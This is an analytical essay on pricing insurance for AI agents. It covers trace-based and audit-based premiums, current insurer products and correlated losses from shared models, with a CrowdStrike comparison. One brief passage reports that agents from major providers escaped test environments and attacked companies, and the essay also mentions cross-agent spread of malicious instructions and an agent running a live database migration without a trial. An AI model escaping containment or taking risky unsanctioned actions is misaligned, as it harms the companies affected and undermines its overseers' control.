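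Claim costs need far more data because claims vary so much in size. Under the same rule, the worked policy would need about 10,900 claims for full weight, but it produces about six a year, so a single year's claim costs would get a weight of about 2%. The insurer can learn something about frequency from the operator's log of small losses, if the operator shares it, but almost all of its information about severity has to come from other sources.

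Frequent model releases make both the operator's own loss data and the outside data less useful. If the operator changed models eight months into the year, only about 33 of its 100 losses come from the current agent, and the weight on its own failure rate drops from 30% to about 18%. The rule then puts more weight on outside data, but much of that describes retired models too. An actuary can give older records less weight, but someone still has to judge how well one model's losses predict the next model's. Trout and colleagues add that a customer's risk can change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal.

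Prices based on scarce data can still be sound. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers, who estimated in advance that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. This precedent for expert judgement is encouraging, but reactors stay in service for decades, while AI models often last less than a year.

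### Pricing from the agent's own traces

Xu and colleagues propose a method, trace-economic underwriting, that doesn't wait for claims. They argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial workflow, so one price per product will be wrong for most customers. Their unit is an episode, meaning one customer, one task and one trace, with the agent confined to a defined role. The calculation has six steps:

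1. A program sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. It scores the call on irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, timing and attribution, which is how clearly the evidence would show that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the weighted sum of the other four. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email and 1 for a permanent deletion, so an action that changes nothing always scores zero.
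3. The risk of the whole trace is 60% of the mean score plus 40% of the average among the worst fifth of actions, which keeps one dangerous call from disappearing among many harmless ones.
4. An S-shaped curve converts that risk into the probability of a claim, *p*.
5. The expected claim follows from the policy's terms, where *v* is the mean attribution score, *ρ* the share of the loss the customer keeps, *S* the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the most the insurer will pay:

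   expected claim = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

6. The premium adds a general loading *θ* and a charge *λ* for the average claim in the worst 5% of cases:

   premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected claim + *λ* × CVaR₉₅

Steps 2 and 5 of this calculation both depend on attribution, so poor evidence lowers the expected claim twice. The damage is the same, but the victim is less likely to be paid.

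In one worked example, a coding agent fixes a date parser and then runs a migration on a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check, and they score zero. The edit scores 0.081 and the migration 0.621, which gives a trace risk of 0.29 and a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the CVaR at about $18,327 and charge 5% for the general loading, 0.3 for the tail and a $50 fee:

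1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

That CVaR looks too low. If a loss happens 22.1% of the time, the worst 5% of cases all contain a loss, so their average can't be below the $29,200 average loss. Using $29,200 would raise the premium to about $15,600.

The three main results rest on different mixtures of evidence, none of which includes an insurance claim from an agent's error.

| Result | Evidence used | What Xu and colleagues assumed |
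|---|---|---|
| Mean pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 per episode | 25,000 simulated episodes | How failure risk shapes a trace, and the size of losses |
| Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged | Real coding traces and the experts' judgement | The dollar amounts, which the audit could not confirm |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% | 1,000 real coding traces | The size of losses, and how much each intervention would prevent |

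The fall in pricing error is the least informative of the three. The simulator drew a probability of failure and then generated the trace from it with some noise, so a method that reads the trace was bound to do well. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the true probabilities. The signal was much weaker in real traces. On 5,000 coding runs, the score ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trained neural network reached only 67.6%, so the difficulty may lie more in the traces than in the scoring rules. The experiment also priced each episode using its finished trace, which an insurer wouldn't have when selling an annual policy. The insurer would have to rely on the customer's past traces or adjust the bill afterwards.

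The experts approved 295 of the 300 cases, but they marked the reasoning behind the loss as fully right in 53.7% of them and partly right in the rest.

The 72% comes from using the same scores to trigger a review, a sandbox or a refusal when the expected saving exceeds the cost. This interrupted 18.8% of episodes and left an average loss of $3,069 in the worst 5% of cases. Stopping every action in a dangerous class interrupted 25.7% of episodes and left an average loss of $5,018 in the worst 5%. The comparison is a good argument for choosing interventions by their expected value, though nobody intervened in the actual runs. Pricing without controls left the tail unchanged, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer.

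Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. With a tail charge of 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulated periods, not counting outside capital or reinsurance. Raising the charge to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but the share of simulated episodes worth insuring without controls fell from 78.7% to 51.5%. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as recommended rates. They also exclude agents with open-ended jobs, because those agents' past traces don't predict their future behavior well.

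### Pricing from tests and audits

Trout and colleagues would use tests of the agent itself to fill the gap left by missing claims. Their schematic formula is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

An insurer would estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which run the agent on realistic tasks. It would estimate severity from incident data, the cost of similar human errors, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent fail as badly as possible. It would measure exposure from the customer's actual AI use, much as some car insurers track how their customers drive.

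There are two strong reasons to base prices on tests. A test applies to the customer's own system, while an industry average mixes well-guarded agents with poorly guarded ones built on the same model. A test can also cover the version the customer is about to use, whereas claims come from versions that are a year or more old. Insurers already use inspections to set prices for other risks. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. US property insurers use a fire-protection score for each community that runs from 0 to 105.5.

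The main objection is that nobody has shown that agents with better test scores later have fewer or smaller claims. A direct check would compare scores at the time of sale with later claims. Fire insurers could check their scores against a long record of fires, but there are still few claims involving agents. Trout and colleagues themselves call standard benchmarks blunt instruments, more useful for sorting applicants than for pricing a particular system.

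They are probably too confident that red teaming bounds the upper end of severity. Red teaming can prove that an agent is able to do something terrible, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it can't, for the same reason that 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A hard cap on payments bounds severity better than any number of failed attacks. The formula can also count a safeguard twice, once through the lower failure rate in the test and again through the discount for system features.

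Cyber insurance offers some indirect evidence that insurers profit from selecting customers carefully. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of large US cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims and certain legal costs as a share of premiums) averaging 29% over recent years, well below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They attribute this to better underwriting and loss control. But ranking insurers by their results would produce a gap even if they differed only in luck, and larger losses would widen it. The evidence would be stronger if insurers that tested their customers in one year had lower claims in the next.

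### What insurers ask applicants now

Insurers are already selling cover without this evidence. In Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary says this cover is hard to price because audit trails are thin and agents' behaviour varies from run to run.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, audits agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025), the results determine whether the company offers cover and at what price. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups, describes limits of up to $50 million and prices that change with quarterly re-tests. Regular re-testing is a sensible response to frequent model updates, provided it covers the system the customer uses. Zeltser warns that a certificate for "the agent" probably doesn't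 cover that system if it has no list of tools, model versions and data flows. Documents alone can satisfy some AIUC-1 requirements.

Two start-ups describe similar methods. Klaimee sets its price from a scan of public data, 30 questions about how the customer governs the agent, and tests of the agent's behaviour. It promises insurance and certification in under 24 hours, which can't leave much time to look for rare damage. Mount says in its Y Combinator launch post that it scans and red-teams the workflow it insures. Neither company's sales description shows how much a given score adds to the premium.

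Larger insurers have mostly adapted their existing products. In April, Cowbell launched a cyber policy that explicitly covers AI-related incidents, with limits of up to $10 million for firms with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026). In November it added a separate agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). QBE's head of cyber says in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) that the company treats AI as amplifying cyber risk, not as a fundamentally new risk. This lets an insurer start from ordinary cyber claims, but those claims mostly involve a security breach, whereas an agent can do damage with access its owner deliberately gave it.

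Trout and colleagues suggest questions an underwriter should ask about such an agent, including whether it recommends actions or carries them out, whether the customer can roll changes back, how often human reviewers override it, and who is responsible for its risks. They think some of the most useful information concerns the people in charge and their track record. That is plausible, and no test of the model would reveal this information. They also warn that customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, sometimes on purpose.

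Human review needs particular attention because its value can change during the policy. The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). If agent B's reviewer starts approving everything in March, a price set in January is too low by a factor of ten before loadings.

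### What would a falling premium show?

Premiums for agent cover can fall for many reasons other than agents doing less damage, even though insurers lose money when they misjudge risk. In the worked policy, cutting the limit from $1 million to $250,000 lowers expected claims by 21% with no change in the agent. Adding an exclusion has a similar effect. If the insurer becomes more comfortable with agents and reduces its tail loading from 25% to 10% of the standard deviation, the premium falls by 14%.

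Competition can push prices down even while losses stay high, so low premiums can be a poor measure of safety. In Insurance Business' *Cowbell launches AI-native underwriting system*, Cowbell's chief executive, Jack Kudale, describes growing pricing pressure in specialty insurance generally, not agent coverage specifically, while the cost of losses remains elevated. Trout and colleagues describe how competition among cyber insurers weakened their ability to demand good security, before the ransomware surge led to an abrupt rise in premiums in 2020 and 2021.

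Insurers typically measure exposure by a company's size or revenue. If a firm's agents do twice as many tasks while its revenue stays the same, its premium per task halves, even though nobody has judged the agents to be safer.

Even a perfectly calculated premium can fail to reflect a large change in damage when the policy's terms stay the same. The table below shows the price of the same policy for the old agent and for its successor, which fails half as often but has a tail index of 1.05.

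| Per year, for 10,000 tasks | Old agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected claims | $190,000 | $183,000 |
| Premium | $333,000 | $333,000 |
| Expected loss above the $1 million limit | $126,000 | $708,000 |
| Total expected damage | $600,000 | $1,050,000 |

The premium stays the same while expected damage rises by 75%, because most of the successor's extra damage lies above the limit. The gap would be much smaller for an agent that couldn't cause a loss of many millions.

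Premiums can still be useful alongside other evidence. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists' malpractice premiums fell substantially while patient deaths fell tenfold, and that insurers had rewarded safer practices with discounts of 15–25%. The lower premiums are convincing evidence of lower risk because the deaths were counted separately.

The most informative price for insuring agents would be a quote repeated every few months for the same hypothetical policy, with the deductible, limit, exclusions, permissions and mix of tasks held fixed. The insurer would publish expected claims per task separately from its loadings, and later publish the claims it paid. A fall in both figures would be good evidence that insured damage per task was falling, though losses above the limit would have to be counted separately.

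## Allowing for failures that hit many users at once

Insurers can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about each customer because good and bad luck average out over thousands of them. This works only if the customers' losses are independent. Losses from agents are not independent, because many customers run the same few models, receive the same updates and share tools and cloud services, so one fault can affect all of them. Insurers call this accumulation risk. It differs from a heavy tail in single losses because the total can be enormous even when each customer's loss is modest.

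### What agents share

Trout and colleagues describe several ways one cause can affect many companies. The right-hand column gives the situation in July 2026, when they published.

| What customers share | How one cause reaches them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The provider changes it for everyone | In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later |
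| A cloud service | An outage stops every agent that runs on it | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of cloud infrastructure |
| An application | One flaw affects all its users | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could leak customer records |
| A weakness common to many models | Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent | Demonstrations only |
| The law | One ruling makes many companies liable | Liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine shifted |
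| An environment with other agents | Agents react to each other in a feedback loop | Odd behaviour, but no catastrophic losses |

A model can also become unavailable to many users at once. Trout and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from June 2026 that the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

They point out that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. That should help a great deal in an outage, but it helps much less if the main model keeps running and starts making plausible mistakes, because nothing triggers the switch.

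### Where the 80% figure comes from

Trout and colleagues write that three providers account for over 80% of "deployments". Elsewhere they call the same figure a share of the market for model APIs, the interfaces applications use to call a model. Their source is Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a venture capital firm's annual report on generative AI in business, which gives Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

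These are shares of enterprise API use, weighted to approximate spending. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US decision-makers, weighted the answers on model use by the scale of each application and checked the results against published financial figures. They also found that only 16% of enterprise deployments were true agents. The data therefore support a claim about spending on models in late 2025, but they don't show that three providers were behind 80% of agents, and they don't cover December 2026.

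The figure also changes quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% in total. That survey covered only 150 people, so some of the increase may come from the change in sample. Menlo also has an interest in Anthropic's share looking large, because it has invested substantially in the company (TechBriefly, 2025). Still, a fault at any of the three would matter unless their shares were far smaller than reported.

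### Why adding customers stops helping

Suppose *N* customers have independent losses, each with variance σ². The variance of their average loss is:

variance of average = σ²/*N*

With enough customers, this gets as close to zero as the insurer likes. Xu and colleagues add a shared fault that happens with probability *q*. In a year without the fault, each customer has its own independent loss, *Y*ⁱᵈ. In a year with it, every customer has a loss caused by the fault, *Y*ˢʸˢ. As *N* grows, the variance of the average now approaches:

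variance floor = *q*(1 − *q*) × [E(*Y*ˢʸˢ) − E(*Y*ⁱᵈ)]²

This formula does not contain *N* because adding customers averages out differences in individual luck, but not a bad year that affects all of them.

Take 10,000 customers and a 1% yearly chance of a common fault. In an ordinary year, customers lose $1,000 each on average. In a year with the fault, they lose $50,000 each on average. The standard deviation between customers is $10,000 in either kind of year. The expected loss per customer is:

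0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,490

The variance floor is 0.01 × 0.99 × $49,000², and its square root is about $4,875. The table compares this with the case where each customer has a separate 1% chance of the same fault.

| Customers | Standard deviation of average loss, separate faults | Standard deviation of average loss, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,125 | $11,125 |
| 100 | $1,113 | $4,977 |
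| 10,000 | $111 | $4,876 |
| 1,000,000 | $11 | $4,875 |

Each customer faces the same risk whether the faults are separate or shared. For an insurer covering all 10,000 customers, the worst plausible year with separate faults costs a little more than the expected $14.9 million. With a shared fault, a typical year costs $10 million, but about one year in 100 costs $500 million.

Spreading customers over several providers lowers the floor without removing it. If a fault hits only a share *s* of customers, its contribution to the variance is multiplied by *s*². If we use Menlo's shares as a rough guide to where the customers are, and give each of the three providers its own 1% chance of a fault, the floor falls from $4,875 to about $2,570. Ten equal providers would lower it to about $1,540, with faults that are more frequent but smaller. Spreading customers doesn't protect against faults that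 come from a shared cloud service or a shared weakness.

### Quiet years and false trends

If each customer in the example runs 1,000 tasks a year, recorded damage is about $1 per task in an ordinary year and $50 per task in a year with a shared fault. The true expected damage is $1.49 per task. There is a 90% chance of seeing no shared fault in ten years, in which case the record understates expected damage by a third the whole time.

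Ten years of this record without the shared fault would cover 100 million tasks but provide only ten observations for estimating the fault's yearly probability. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, those ten years would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%. Three years without the fault, roughly the length of the public record on AI incidents, would rule out only those above 63%.

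The damage to a trend can be worse. Suppose better models halve the ordinary loss, from $1 to $0.50 per task, while growing dependence on one provider doubles the chance of a shared fault from 1% to 2%:

before: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $50 = $1.49

after: 0.98 × $0.50 + 0.02 × $50 = $1.49

Expected damage per task hasn't changed. But there is a 97% chance that neither year contains a fault, and the operator would then record a fall of about 50%. With 10,000 customers, that fall would easily pass an ordinary significance test, because the test treats the customers as independent. An analyst who happened to start the series in a fault year would wrongly report an improvement of around 98% the following year.

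It seems best to report the ordinary loss per task, which a large operator can measure well, alongside a separate scenario for a shared fault. The analyst would state the probability and size assumed in the scenario and vary them to show how much they matter. If a shared fault occurs, the analyst should record it as one event with many losses, since treating 10,000 losses from one bad update as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence would make any estimate look far too precise. Near misses, such as updates that a provider withdraws before they do damage, are also useful evidence and probably happen often enough to count.

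### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured comparison comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its product. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but recovery took days because many machines needed repair by hand.

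The insurer Parametrix estimated that month that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because policies had large deductibles and low limits. The risk modelling firm CyberCube put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. These were early estimates from models, not totals of claims paid.

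The full cost is much less certain. Trout and colleagues give US losses of "some tens of billions", but one of the two articles they cite is about the $5.4 billion estimate. Smaller firms and indirect losses could account for a large difference, though nobody seems to have measured them carefully. It is fairly clear that someone tracking only insured losses would have missed most of the damage.

No AI agent failure on this scale appears to have happened by early December 2026. Trout and colleagues wrote in July that attacks exploiting weaknesses common to many models had not produced a major loss. At the end of August, Insurance Journal reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped test environments and attacked companies, without reported damage. Those were separate incidents rather than one fault spreading to many customers. Smaller shared failures may have gone unnoticed,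 particularly if their costs are hidden in other insurance claims, as Allianz warned in November.

I would not take much comfort from CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of the update.

A subtle fault in an agent is less obvious than a crashed computer, so the agent could keep issuing wrong refunds for days before anyone connected one company's losses with another's.

### How insurers are responding

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. This makes it hard for insurers to see how losses from a single failure could add up across policies. One bad model update might lead to a cyber claim at one company, a professional liability claim at another and a lawsuit against the directors of a third, and an insurer that sold all three policies may never have calculated its combined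 exposure.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from silence on AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions, according to research by the broker Willis described in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). Standard wording that took effect in January 2026 lets US insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that by July, regulators had approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers had filed.

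Explicit cover is growing too. In August 2026 Insurance Journal named Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among the companies selling it, while MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber wording. The largest limits were about $50 million in July. Trout and colleagues say that insurers manage accumulation by setting low limits and excluding events such as large outages at a model provider. They consider the current risk low or manageable on those terms, but expect that to change quickly.

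Excluding the provider's failures from coverage protects the insurer but leaves the customer with the loss. The exclusion is also hard to enforce, because someone has to show whether a mistake came from the model or from how the customer set it up. That may mean rerunning the same prompts on the model alone. Without good logs, the insurer and the customer would argue about the cause after the loss.

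An aggregate limit caps what one policy pays over a year. If every customer in the example had a $20,000 limit, the fault year would cost the insurer at most $200 million instead of $500 million. That is still 20 times an ordinary year, because a limit on each policy doesn't limit how many policies pay at once. A cap on all claims from one event would limit the total, but the contract would have to define an event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. For agents, the dispute might be whether similar errors at 500 companies, all caused by one bad dataset, are one event.

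Disaster scenarios help insurers estimate such totals in advance. The insurance market Lloyd's of London published a set in January 2025, and cyber insurers have modelled failures of large cloud providers for years. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues called for similar work on AI, with a defined event, a path by which losses spread, and an estimate of the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. They said nobody was systematically tracking what share of agents relied on the same three model providers. That share is the most important number in any such scenario, and modellers will have to guess it until someone tracks it.

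### Uninsurable, or insurable up to a cap?

The argument that shared failures are uninsurable rests on the variance floor. Insurance works best with many independent risks, but here each new customer adds to the loss from a single failure as well as to the premiums. In the example, an insurer that collected only the expected $14.9 million would need about $485 million of extra capital to survive a fault year. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, it costs the insurer $39 million a year. This raises the price per customer from $1,490 to about $5,370 before expenses, which most customers would presumably refuse to pay.

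An insurer can limit its share of the loss by capping its total payments to all customers, say at $50 million a year. Expected claims then fall to $10.4 million and the capital costs about $3 million, so the price is about $1,360 per customer. The CrowdStrike outage is some evidence that markets can handle events of moderate size. Even CyberCube's upper estimate of $1.5 billion was about a tenth of the global cyber insurance market in 2025, which Insurance Journal puts at nearly $15 billion.

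This reply is convincing, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage. In a fault year, the other $450 million falls on customers or on whoever has agreed to cover the next layer. Trout and colleagues accept both sides of the argument, depending on the size of the loss. They think private markets could, with difficulty, cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer virtually nothing for those above $50 billion.

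For the upper layers, they discuss three sources of money, all of them still proposals for AI in July 2026:

- **A mutual** would have the leading AI developers insure one another, as nuclear plant operators do. Its members would have strong reasons to check each other's safety, but a pool of so few companies would spread the risk poorly.
- **Catastrophe bonds** pay investors a high return and take their money if a defined disaster occurs. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.
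- **A government backstop** would pay above a fixed amount. US nuclear power has one: insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government stands behind the rest.

Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that pricing each customer accurately is not enough, and that shared losses need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support. If taxpayers bear the worst losses, however, companies may take less care to avoid depending on one provider. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence of this problem in the US terrorism insurance programme, and suggest that a government could demand security measures or premiums in return for its support. They argue for agreeing terms early, citing the aftermath of September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, aircraft were grounded and major construction projects stopped until the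 government stepped in.
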